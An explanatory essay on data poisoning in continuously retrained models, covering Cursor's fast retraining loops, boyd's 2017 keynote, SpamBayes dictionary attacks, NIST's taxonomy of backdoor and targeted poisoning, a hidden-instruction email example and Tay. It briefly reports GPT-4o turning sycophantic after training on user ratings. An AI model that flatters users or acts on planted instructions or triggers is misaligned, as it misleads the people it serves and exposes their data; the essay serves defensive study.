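# Training-data manipulation as a security risk in continuously retrained models

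## How data flows back into a model that is retrained

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the manipulator wants. Any machine-learning model is vulnerable in principle, because it learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Poisoning is a constant concern for models that developers repeatedly retrain on material from outside the company, such as web pages, clicks, ratings and conversations. It differs from evasion, in which someone alters an input so that a finished model errs on it, without changing the model.

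### Examples, labels and loss

A spam filter, for example, is trained on emails that each have a label, the answer the filter should give (spam or not spam). The filter's parameters are the numbers it uses to turn an email into a guess. A simple filter may have one parameter per word, while a large language model has billions. The loss measures how far a guess is from the label, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss over the examples.

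Suppose the filter gives an email a 90% chance of being spam. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled answer, whether or not that label is true. If the label is "spam", the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.1, and training barely moves the parameters. If somebody has marked the same email "not spam", the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, and training moves the parameters much further in the opposite direction.

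Many current models also learn from rewards and human ratings, which are looser forms of feedback than labels. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an action, such as a line of code or a reply, and the training system gives it a numerical score called the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Preference tuning similarly uses people's ratings to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

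### The retraining loop

The model in service at round t has parameters θₜ. People use the model, and its surroundings produce new data Dₜ. A selection rule S keeps a subset of the data, Kₜ = S(Dₜ). Training on Kₜ, with or without older data, gives a candidate θ′. If the candidate passes the developers' tests, it goes into service as θₜ₊₁; otherwise, θₜ stays in service.

θₜ → Dₜ → Kₜ = S(Dₜ) → θ′ → tests → θₜ₊₁

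This cycle is called the retraining loop. In continuous retraining, the loop repeats on newly arrived data, whether each round takes a second or half a year. The data Dₜ depends partly on the model θₜ, because users can react only to what the model showed them. For example, if a coding assistant never suggests a particular software library, Dₜ will contain no accepted suggestions of that library.

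### How long an old example counts

Developers feed new data back into a model in four main ways, which differ in how long a single example keeps its influence. The difference is easy to calculate for a toy model with one parameter, its estimate of a restaurant's average rating. Each round brings n new ratings. The last column below gives the share of the estimate that comes from one particular rating.

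| Regime | What a round trains on | Weight of one old rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on a growing archive | Everything kept so far, starting from scratch | 1/(nT) once the archive holds T rounds; it shrinks but never reaches zero |
| Retraining on a sliding window | The last W rounds only, starting from scratch | 1/(nW) while the rating is in a full window, then zero |
| Fine-tuning from the last version | The new round only, starting from θₜ | (η/n)(1 − η)ᵏ after k further rounds |
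| Online learning | Each rating as it arrives | α(1 − α)ᵐ after m further ratings |

Here η is the fraction of the way that one round of fine-tuning moves the estimate towards the new round's average, and α is the corresponding fraction for a single rating in online learning.

With 1,000 ratings a round, a rating in the archive has a weight of 1 in 10,000 after ten rounds and 1 in 100,000 after a hundred. In a window of five rounds, it has a weight of 1 in 5,000 and then drops out. Under fine-tuning with η = 0.1, it starts at 1 in 10,000 and loses half its weight about every 6.6 rounds. In online learning with α = 0.001, the weight halves after about 693 further ratings, which could take minutes on a busy service or months on a quiet one. The step size matters as much as the regime, because online learning gives every rating equal weight, as the archive does, if α shrinks in inverse proportion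 to the number of ratings seen so far.

The toy model makes forgetting look more reliable than it is. Every new rating affects its single parameter, whereas a training example in a large model mostly affects behaviour on similar inputs. A planted answer to a question that few other people ask could survive many rounds of fine-tuning because no later data affect it. Developers who find a bad example in an archive can delete it and retrain from scratch, but deleting it after fine-tuning leaves its effect in the parameters.

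### Two fast loops at Cursor

Engineers at Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, have published the timings of two retraining loops. The first retrains Tab, the editor's autocomplete model. Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If its confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Acceptances and rejections provide the training signal, so programmers label the data as they work.

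In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model when to suggest as well as what to suggest. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

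The update moves the parameters along the average of

∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a)

where π(a|s, θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ makes suggestion a when the code is in state s. The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the suggestion likelier. The second is the reward, which sets how far the parameters move and whether they move towards the suggestion or away from it. The user supplies s, the code on the screen, and settles the sign of R with a keypress. Cursor supplies the model and the reward formula.

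This method needs suggestions from the version that Cursor is currently training, so the company has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. Jain estimated that rolling out a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, with new models reaching users "frequently throughout the day". At 400 million requests a day, about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, though not all of them lead to a suggestion and some users' data are unavailable for training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

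In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the editor records how users respond, and Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) from those interactions into rewards. The systems then use the rewards to calculate adjustments to all the model's weights. Before release, Cursor tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch any significant loss of ability. The whole process takes about five hours.

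The signals are less direct than a keypress. In a comparison on live users, Jackson and colleagues found that edits from the retrained Composer 1.5 stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. They call the objective noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data, which should limit any one user's influence on a single update. Tests of general coding ability are a weaker protection, because they should stop a version that has become worse overall but could miss a change confined to a few unusual inputs. Both loops in effect fine-tune the last version, at a pace that approaches online learning.

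It is unclear whether either loop still runs at that speed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that model's gains to harder training environments, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor had, and written hints inserted at the point of a mistake, but it does not mention the five-hour cycle. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Neither source describes how Tab or Composer now learns.

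The later models show how user interactions that one training loop used for a few hours can be stored and shape a different model months later. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Restarting from the base model discards whatever the previous version learned from live users, unless the developers train on those users' data again, which they can do if they stored the interactions. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, reports that the company and SpaceXAI jointly trained that larger model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' exchanges with coding agents.

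### Chat models and their releases

Large chat models usually change in releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. That is about one every ten weeks, enough time for some 350 Composer cycles. For each update, OpenAI's developers take a base model already trained on a large body of text, train it on examples of ideal responses, and then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. They put candidate models through automated tests, trials by expert staff, safety evaluations and a comparison on a small share of users.

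On this description, an old rating keeps affecting the model for as long as the developers feed it, or a reward signal derived from it, into new training runs. The slower schedule gives reviewers more than five hours, but a fault they miss can stay in service until the next release unless somebody notices and reverses it. OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update, which had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The company began the withdrawal three days after the rollout finished.

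### Who supplies the data

A provider's terms determine which users' behaviour can enter training. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, customers who switch on Privacy Mode keep their data out of Cursor's training. If they switch it off, the company may train its models on their code, prompts and editor actions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such policies, recorded the same clause on 9 September 2026, after Cursor's sale to SpaceX. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that ChatGPT ratings have been used as a reward signal, but it does not set out terms of consent.

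An opt-out protects the people who use it, but it also changes the mix of data that remains. In a hypothetical service with a million accounts, a manipulator controls 1,000, or 0.1%. If 60% of the honest users opt out and the manipulator does not, the manipulator's share of the contributing accounts rises to about 0.25%. The share held by manipulators rises whenever honest users are more likely than manipulators to opt out.

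### Where an outsider can write to the loop

Dₜ itself is the part of the retraining process that the most people can influence. Anyone who publishes a web page can add to the text that developers gather for a base model, and anyone with an account can write prompts, upload documents or open a codebase in the editor. Users can also bring in material they didn't write. For example, a programmer who opens a stranger's project in a coding tool may pass the stranger's text into the training data.

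User reactions are a second channel. Keypresses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, complaints, and what later happens to an edit all become rewards. Manipulating a model through these signals is called feedback manipulation, a form of data poisoning. Where a company pays people to write or rate examples, those people can also add data to the retraining loop, though the company at least knows who they are.

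Outsiders can also affect the selection rule S if it relies on their behaviour, for instance by keeping popular pages or dropping posts that users have reported. Someone who files false reports changes what the model learns from without adding any data. Selection can also go wrong by accident. Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

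Tests before release are a less obvious entry point for manipulation. OpenAI's small-scale comparisons measure ratings and usage patterns among the users who try a candidate model, so the people whose reactions help train a model can also help decide whether it is released. An organised group of users could in principle influence both training and release, although its members would have to be in the test sample to affect release.

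A company that starts from another developer's model, as Cursor did with Moonshot's, inherits the effects of any data outsiders managed to put into that developer's training set. The company's own rule for selecting training data is never applied to that earlier data.

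## danah boyd's argument that training data is a security problem

Outsiders can insert data into a retraining loop at several points, but this is a security risk only if somebody wants to exploit it. danah boyd (2017) argued that plenty of people did. In *Your data is being manipulated*, her keynote at the Strata Data Conference in New York that September, she warned data engineers that organised groups were interested in the data companies use to "train and improve their systems". boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded the research institute Data & Society and was also a researcher at Microsoft.

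### From gamed rankings to training sets

Her first example is Google bombing, in which people organise links to a page to move it up the search results. This works because PageRank, the method behind Google's early success, ranks a page by the links that point to it. In 2003 Senator Rick Santorum publicly compared homosexuality to bestiality and paedophilia, and the journalist Dan Savage asked his readers for a way to memorialise the scandal. One of them built a website that gave the senator's name a sexual meaning, and large numbers of people linked to it.

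Social media offered more targets, and boyd said anyone could buy followers, likes and comments on almost every major site for $5. She also linked political manipulation to earlier pranks, in which people who spread links to a Rick Astley song for fun learned how to make content travel. The network behind "Pizzagate", a false story about a child-abuse ring at a Washington pizzeria, used fake accounts to push the story to journalists. Its members hoped journalists would deny it, because people who distrust the press would take a denial as a sign that there was some truth in it. boyd concluded that people will game any system a company builds on public signals, "for fun, profit, politics, ideology, and power".

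Her second premise is that these networks, along with state actors, were turning to training data. Computer scientists had long downloaded posts from Reddit and Twitter to train models that detect depression, rank news or hold conversations. Her third premise is that cleaning such data will not keep manipulators out. Engineers may exclude certain forums, or posts with certain words, but they face people "who are trying to guess what you'll do". Anyone who builds a system on data must therefore ask who could corrupt that data, how and why.

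Manipulation is deliberate, unlike the bias boyd had discussed earlier in the talk using Latanya Sweeney's study of racially skewed advertisements. She compared companies' neglect of manipulation to the decades they spent ignoring software vulnerabilities until breaches reached the news. *Who Controls Our Algorithmic Future?* (2017), BigDATAwire's report on the conference, describes her making the comparison more directly on stage and calling on people to think about "security in a data driven world".

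She complained that technology companies had moved to a "perpetual beta", in which the public finds a product's faults after release. This works badly when some people want to exploit the faults, and boyd added that outsiders had no private way to report what they found. She therefore asked developers to build adversarial testing and auditing into their work, to assess the biases of every dataset, and to put as much effort into monitoring how systems evolve as into building models. She also passed on her colleague Matt Goerzen's proposal that companies invite "white hat trolls" to attack their systems. The name comes from white-hat hackers, who break into computer systems to help the owners secure them. *Beyond the Lulz*, a session Goerzen held with Donovan and Matthews (2018) at the hacker conference DEF CON, covered how such trolls might audit platforms or propose controls.

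### The claim about constant retraining

boyd said little about retraining. Her phrase "train and improve" covers updates to existing products, and she wanted companies to watch their systems change, but she did not argue that frequent retraining makes a model easier to manipulate.

The argument about constant retraining comes from Lorica and Loukides, who wrote in 2019 that "Any machine learning system that constantly trains itself is vulnerable to poisoning." They cite boyd for a different point, that companies should treat such incidents as malicious corruption of their data, not as pranks or algorithmic errors. Their leading example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which boyd does not mention in the text of her keynote. Their other examples of constantly trained systems are hypothetical: a call-centre bot that behaves like Tay, a recommendation engine that steers home buyers away from certain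 districts, and a medical system that learns the wrong drug doses.

The word "any" makes the claim too broad. Outsiders have no obvious way to tamper with the training data of a model that constantly retrains by playing chess against itself, or on readings from sensors in a locked factory. The claim holds only if an adversary can get data into the training set. Many products allow this by design because, as Lorica and Loukides observe, even a simple preference engine has to update itself as its users make new choices.

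They also count "black hat" search engine optimisation, the use of link schemes and similar tricks to raise a page's ranking, as an early form of poisoning. Strictly, a link scheme is data poisoning only when the search company trains a model on those links, and a ranking formula may not be trained at all. The comparison is still useful because in both cases an outsider's data can change the results that everybody else sees, whereas evasion produces a wrong answer only for the altered input.

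### What computer scientists already knew

Researchers had described the problem more than a decade before the keynote. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes what the system learns by influencing its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the system for weaknesses.
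- **Specificity.** An attack can be targeted at one input, such as a particular email, or indiscriminate, or anywhere in between.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

Data poisoning is a causative attack, and evasion is an exploratory one. Barreno and colleagues also recognized that a continuously retrained system changes its predictions over time, which gives an adversary a chance to influence the change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect. They wrote that online learning "potentially simplifies causative attacks". Lorica and Loukides made a less cautious version of this claim 13 years later.

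In 2008 the same group showed that an attacker needs little access. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, on everyone's email, and that an attacker can send messages that end up in the training set. They called this the contamination assumption, the premise missing from the 2019 claim.

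SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

score(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. The filter then adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen and combines the most telling scores in a message.

In a toy training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, the word "trellis" appears in one spam email and ten legitimate ones, so its score is 1/11, or 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 spam emails, each containing a whole dictionary, the word is then in 102 of 5,101 spam emails and its score rises to 0.91. A common word's score rises less. For a word that appears in 50 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, it goes from 0.05 to 0.13. But a typical email contains some less common words, and the attack raises all of their scores at once. Every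 attack email is correctly labeled as spam, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

In the experiment, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones made the filter so likely to remove legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing from keeping it on. The attack is often summarized as "1% of the training messages", but Nelson and colleagues note that the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

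A second attack aimed to block one particular email. The researchers gave the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing rival bids. They added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 and tested the attack on 20 target messages. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in a target, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues later extended the analysis in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that grew out of a 2010 talk. They classified attacks on online learning and modelled what an adversary can do. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), this research on spam, malware and network intrusion had surprisingly little contact with newer work on altered images.

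### What boyd added

The technical work already considered attackers' motives, but the spammer and the contractor described by Nelson and colleagues both want money. boyd added people who manipulate systems for amusement or out of political conviction. A defence that makes an attack unprofitable will deter a spammer but may not deter a troll.

She drew attention to coordination as well. The attacker in the spam experiments can be a single sender, but thousands of real people can each add one link to a Google bomb, so limiting what any one account contributes would not stop it. She also blamed institutional causes that the equations for a spam filter do not include: release schedules, the decline of internal testing and the lack of a reporting channel.

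In her keynote, boyd did not provide a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Nelson and colleagues specified that their attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the filter would always learn from the message as spam. In their dictionary attack, the attacker controlled between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. Other researchers can use those limits to calculate the damage and test a defence. The keynote does not give enough detail to calculate how many Reddit accounts an attacker would need to spoil a model that detects depression.

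Her colleagues Goerzen, Watkins and Lim developed her approach into a qualitative framework, "sociotechnical security", in *Entanglements and Exploits* (2019). Security analysis traditionally begins with a thing to protect, such as a state or a computer system with clear boundaries. They argued that threats on social platforms emerge from how people and technical systems interact, and that analysts should look at the harm to participating communities. On this view, a manipulated model can be a security failure even if nobody has broken into a server and the model's average accuracy has not changed.

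In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman report a similar argument from Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. He told security researchers in 2019 that most of the human harm from technology comes from "abuse", which he defined as the technically correct use of a product to cause harm. Feedback manipulation fits that definition because the product invites users to click, rate and report.

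boyd took up the sociotechnical theme herself in December 2018, when she gave a keynote called *A Sociotechnical Approach to Security in Machine Learning* (2018). The occasion was a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the NeurIPS (2018) programme lists the talk without an abstract. A lecture from 2020, posted as *danah boyd Closing Keynote NISO Plus 2020* (2023), gives a better record of her later position. In it she said that people try to interfere with data as soon as the data carry power, and that they had done so with the United States census since 1790. She called removing bias a reasonable measure but a "Band-Aid", and said that designers should start by assuming that adversaries will attack.

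### How well the premises hold

The history of people gaming systems supports the first premise, although boyd chose cases in which the manipulation worked and did not say how often it fails. One of her examples may not involve manipulation. She described a colleague who studies white supremacists and could not open Amazon, Netflix or YouTube without seeing recommendations for neo-Nazi content. Ordinary personalisation based on the colleague's own research could explain those recommendations.

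The second premise was a forecast. boyd said she was watching "countless actors" experiment with public data, but she named none who had corrupted a training set, and she conceded that most successful attacks of this kind were happening in research. A sceptic could say she had shown that manipulators had a motive and an opportunity to corrupt training data, but not that any had done so. The best answer is a precedent from software security. Goerzen and Coleman recount how software companies in the 1990s dismissed the flaws that hackers reported to them as "theoretical". A hacker group called the L0pht adopted the slogan "make the theoretical practical" and released a tool that extracted passwords from Windows. Because those flaws had been real all along, the precedent is a good reason to act before the first disaster, but it cannot show that manipulators had already moved on to training data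 in 2017.

Her most vivid technical example does not support her argument. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had altered images of stop signs so that a neural network read them as yield signs while people still saw stop signs. The images changed nothing in the network's training data, so the experiment demonstrates evasion. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) points out that attackers may poison a training set to make later evasion easier, but the stop-sign experiment is still evidence of a different vulnerability from the one boyd describes.

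The same paper disputes her third premise, claiming that developers can prevent causative attacks by curating training data carefully and protecting it with authentication, encryption and database security. These measures would work for a company that produces all its own data, but they do much less for one that collects data from strangers. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that an attacker who cannot get into an existing database may still be able to supply new training data, for example by submitting malware samples to a public collection that security companies learn from.

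Filters also perform worse against people who expect them. If a filter removes 99% of the abusive posts in a test sample, but the people who wrote those posts were not trying to evade it, that rate is a poor guide to how it will perform against people who are. Someone who learns that the filter uses a list of 500 banned words can avoid them all, and it will catch none of that person's posts. Manipulators can also turn a filter against others. Lorica and Loukides describe "Google bowling", in which someone creates masses of links to a competitor's website, hoping that Google will punish the competitor for buying them.

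Still, some forms of cleaning work better than others. Nelson and colleagues tested a method that trains the spam filter with and without each email and rejects emails that make the results much worse. This greatly reduced the damage from the dictionary attack. They admitted that attackers could adapt to simpler checks on an email's size or vocabulary, and they chose not to pursue that arms race. boyd was right that a fixed list of exclusions will not stop a determined manipulator, but if she meant that cleaning achieves nothing, the spam experiments contradict her.

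Her optimism about generative adversarial networks (GANs) has aged less well. A GAN consists of two models trained against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into fake examples, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an example is real. In the standard version, D tries to maximise the following quantity and G tries to minimise it:

E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is the average and x is an example from the training data. Training rewards the discriminator for accepting whatever is in that data, so it learns to treat a planted example as genuine. A GAN can help developers explore where a model goes wrong, but it gives them no independent check on whether someone has tampered with the dataset.

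The papers accepted for the 2018 NeurIPS workshop suggest that security researchers were focusing on approaches other than GANs. Only one has "GAN" in its title, and it presents PassGAN, a password-guessing system more obviously useful to an attacker than to a defender. The talks on defence dealt mainly with robust training methods and mathematical guarantees. But boyd had offered GANs as one example of a wider hope that researchers would build adversarial thinking into model development. The workshop itself, which Papernot chaired, is evidence that they were doing so, and one of its talks proposed an adversarial method of uncovering catastrophic failures.

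### What it costs to treat users as adversaries

Defences against manipulators also limit honest users. Barreno and colleagues made this trade-off explicit with a technique called regularisation, which penalises a model for moving too far from what its developers already believed. Suppose a review site estimates a restaurant's rating f by minimising

Σ(rᵢ − f)² + λ(f − 3.5)²

where the rᵢ are customers' ratings, 3.5 stars is the average for all restaurants, and λ sets how strongly the estimate sticks to that average. A very good restaurant has 100 honest ratings that average 4.5. A rival adds 20 fake one-star ratings.

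| | Before the attack | After the attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation (λ = 0) | 4.50 | 3.92 | 0.58 |
| Strong regularisation (λ = 100) | 4.00 | 3.73 | 0.27 |

Regularisation more than halves the damage from the attack, but it lowers the restaurant's rating by half a star even when there is no attack. In this example, the regularised estimate ends up further from the truth than the unregularised one. The distortion is greatest for restaurants that differ most from the average. It would be smaller if the site started with a more accurate estimate for this restaurant.

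Deciding who counts as an adversary is harder than choosing λ. The people who linked to the Santorum website were manipulating a search engine, but they were also responding to a senator who had insulted them. In her 2020 lecture, boyd mentioned people who put their fitness trackers on their dogs because their insurance costs depended on their step counts. They falsified their records, but they have little in common with a propaganda network. Goerzen and Coleman argue for always asking whom security serves, because making one group more secure can make another less secure.

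Another drawback is secrecy. Users may want to know how a system judges them, but Lorica and Loukides warn that explaining too much helps people game it. They cite Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting faked images, who has held back new techniques for about a year to keep them from forgers. A company could use the same reasoning to justify never telling users how its system judges them.

boyd has a fair reply to much of this. She did not ask companies to shut the public out, and most of her remedies apply to the developers: they should test their own systems, examine their own data and watch what their models become. White hat trolls would give outsiders a bigger role than they had before. The arrangement has a weakness that Goerzen and Coleman found in the history of hacking, where many hackers lost their willingness to confront software companies once they worked for them. They add that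 the business model itself may be what makes a platform easy to abuse, and that companies do not usually pay security researchers to question it. A troll whom the company invites could show that its filter is easy to fool. Whether the product should be learning from clicks in the first place is a question that the company would probably keep for itself.

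## Telling poisoning apart from bias, drift, evasion and protest

boyd's keynote put biased advertising, an altered stop sign and manipulated training data side by side. These problems need different remedies. A company can correct biased data by collecting better data, but a manipulator will react to the correction.

### A problem with two levels

To poison a model, a manipulator has to anticipate somebody else's training run. In mathematical terms, this is one optimisation problem inside another:

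choose M from A to maximise V(θ*), where θ* = argmin L(θ; S(H ∪ M))

H is the honest data and M is the data the manipulator supplies. A is the set of data the manipulator could supply, given their budget, number of accounts and the site's rules. The developer pools H and M, applies the selection rule S, and trains on what remains. L is the loss, and "argmin" means the parameters θ that make it smallest, so θ* is the trained model. V measures how well that model serves the manipulator. If an insider alters existing records, M is the altered records and H is the rest.

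The restaurant in the earlier example has 100 honest ratings averaging 4.5 stars, on a site that shows the plain average. A rival who wants to bring that average below 4 can work out from the site's method that 17 fake one-star ratings are enough. If the site discards one-star ratings from new accounts, the rival needs 26 two-star ratings instead.

With a large model, nobody can solve the problem exactly, because testing each possible M would take another training run. Manipulators instead guess, or try something and observe the result. Their attempts count as poisoning even when they fail, because the definition depends on what they are trying to do.

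Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad. It includes a user who gives a bad answer a thumbs-down in the hope of improving the chatbot, since that user is also deliberately adding training data to change a model. But the user's rating is a judgement of the answer, as the developer assumes, while the rival's ratings are not judgements of the restaurant's food. Poisoning therefore requires a mismatch between what the data are and what the developer takes them to be. An organised campaign of sincere ratings is a borderline case, because every rating is genuine but the organisers have changed who submits ratings.

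### Goals, access and knowledge

The standard classification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. For data poisoning, the main goals look like this in a spam filter:

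| Goal | Example | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | The filter blocks so much legitimate mail that people switch it off | Availability breakdown |
| Chosen errors | The filter blocks one competitor's bid | Integrity violation, by targeted poisoning |
| Backdoor | The filter accepts any email that contains a secret phrase | Integrity violation, by backdoor poisoning |

The two spam experiments by Nelson and colleagues fit the first two rows. A backdoor requires more access, because the manipulator has to plant the trigger in the training data and later put it into an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control of both. A backdoor is also hard to notice, because the filter can work normally on every email without the trigger.

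Sources define "integrity" and "availability" differently, which the table doesn't show. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* uses "integrity" for false predictions that benefit the attacker and "availability" for false predictions that hurt others. Training a lending model to refuse loans to one ethnic group would be an attack on availability under these definitions. Under NIST's, it would be an integrity violation, because the model still works but produces the errors the attacker chose.

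Attackers' access to training data varies a great deal. An attacker with what NIST calls "training data control" can insert or modify examples, but may not be able to choose their labels. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked under that limit. Someone who rates a chatbot's replies chooses the prompt and the rating, but not the reply. Insiders may be able to change everything. O'Reilly points out that many employees, consultants and contractors can reach a company's training data with little oversight, and could relabel past cases so that the model learns to offer large loans to people like themselves. NIST classifies direct changes to a model's parameters as a separate attack, called model poisoning.

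An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) to black-box (little or nothing). A white-box attacker knows H, S and L and could in principle work out what any M would do. Vassilev and colleagues say researchers study such attackers mainly to test systems against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical, because an attacker needs only the interfaces open to ordinary users.

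### Intent, pathway and effect

Other problems can produce the same symptoms as poisoning. The examples below involve a spam filter, except the last, which involves an AI assistant that reads email.

| Problem | Example | Deliberate? | Enters through training data? | What separates it from poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in honest data | The filter learned mostly from English mail and blocks Polish mail | No | Yes | Intent |
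| Concept drift | A bank starts sending legitimate emails in a style that only fraudsters used before | No | Yes | Intent |
| Random error | A user clicks "spam" by mistake | No | Yes | Intent |
| Evasion | A spammer misspells "lottery" to get past the filter | Yes | No | Pathway |
| Instructions hidden in text read at run time | Invisible text in an email tells the assistant to forward the inbox | Yes | No | Pathway |

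Poisoning differs from the three accidents in intent and from the two other attacks in pathway. NIST's definitions also require intent, describing both availability and integrity attacks as "deliberate interference". The effect doesn't distinguish poisoning from the others, because the same email could be lost in every case, but it can provide evidence. Mistaken clicks tend to scatter in all directions, while fake ratings from a rival all push the same way. Bias also pushes in one direction, however, so a consistent pattern does not prove intent.

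The distinction between drift and poisoning matters most for a continuously retrained model. Drift is a real change in the world that makes a model less accurate as its training data becomes outdated, and retraining is the usual remedy. Retraining on poisoned data teaches the model a change that never happened. If a developer mistakes poisoning for drift, retraining will speed up the damage. The opposite mistake will keep an outdated model in service. The developer can't detect the difference from the definitions alone, and this problem grows over many rounds of retraining.

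Evasion can also change the next model, as when a misspelled spam email gets past the filter and the company stores it as an example of legitimate mail. Under the definition used here, this is poisoning only if the spammer meant to influence that model, but the developer must do the same cleanup either way.

Hidden instructions raise a similar problem, because a chatbot may read a web page while answering a question and a developer may also collect the page for training. This makes it hard to classify the influence of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, on chatbots' answers. Investigators can repeat the question in a new conversation with the chatbot's web access turned off. If the planted claim still appears, it is probably in the model's parameters.

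### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults, on Twitter. It withdrew Tay within a day because the bot was posting racist and sexist messages. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. Since Microsoft had advertised Tay as getting smarter the more people chatted with it, the obvious conclusion was that those users had taught it to be racist.

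The public evidence does not establish that users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write offensive posts. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after the words "repeat after me", and many of its worst posts were such repetitions, which require no learning. Other offensive posts came without the command. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Users could have taught Tay to talk like this during its day online, but the reply could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build the bot before its release.

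Microsoft did not say in its apology what the vulnerability was or how Tay's model had changed. The natural test would be to ask Tay the same questions before and after its day on Twitter, from new accounts with no conversation history. If only the later version gave racist answers, users had changed the model. Users clearly manipulated Tay deliberately, but without such a comparison, data poisoning is unproven. At least some of the manipulation was closer to giving Tay instructions at run time.

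### Sweeney's arrest-record advertisements

Sweeney's study presents the opposite difficulty, a plausible pathway with no evidence of intent. In September and October 2012, she searched for 2,184 full names of real people on Google.com and Reuters.com and recorded the advertisements Google delivered. Many came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some of these suggested the person had been arrested, whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

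| Instant Checkmate advertisements | Black-identifying first names | White-identifying first names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com: ads using the word "arrest" | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Google.com: ads suggesting an arrest | 92% of 366 | 80% of 66 |

Recalculating the chi-square test from the Reuters counts gives 14.32, the same value she reported, and a gap of that size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The study's best-known figure, which Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* repeats, is that black-identifying names were 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest. That figure comes from dividing the rounded percentages, 60 by 48, while the unrounded counts give 24%. Both figures compare the wording of the advertisements that appeared, and the share suggesting an arrest differed by about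 11 percentage points.

boyd simplified the result when she told her audience that "only black names" produced advertisements for criminal justice products. Nearly half of the company's advertisements for white-identifying names on Reuters used the word "arrest", and for the name Dustin the figure was 81%. For Imani, a black-identifying name, 75% were neutral.

According to boyd, the pattern arose because people searching for black names were more likely to click on such advertisements. Sweeney offered this only as one possible cause. An advertiser can give Google several versions of a text. Google's system weights them equally at first, then more often shows the versions that attract more clicks. But Instant Checkmate might have supplied different texts for different names. The company told Sweeney that it assigned texts by groups of last names, not by first names. Sweeney wrote that she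 did not yet know who or what was to blame. According to Privacy International, both companies denied racial profiling, and the exact cause was hard to find without more access to Google's system.

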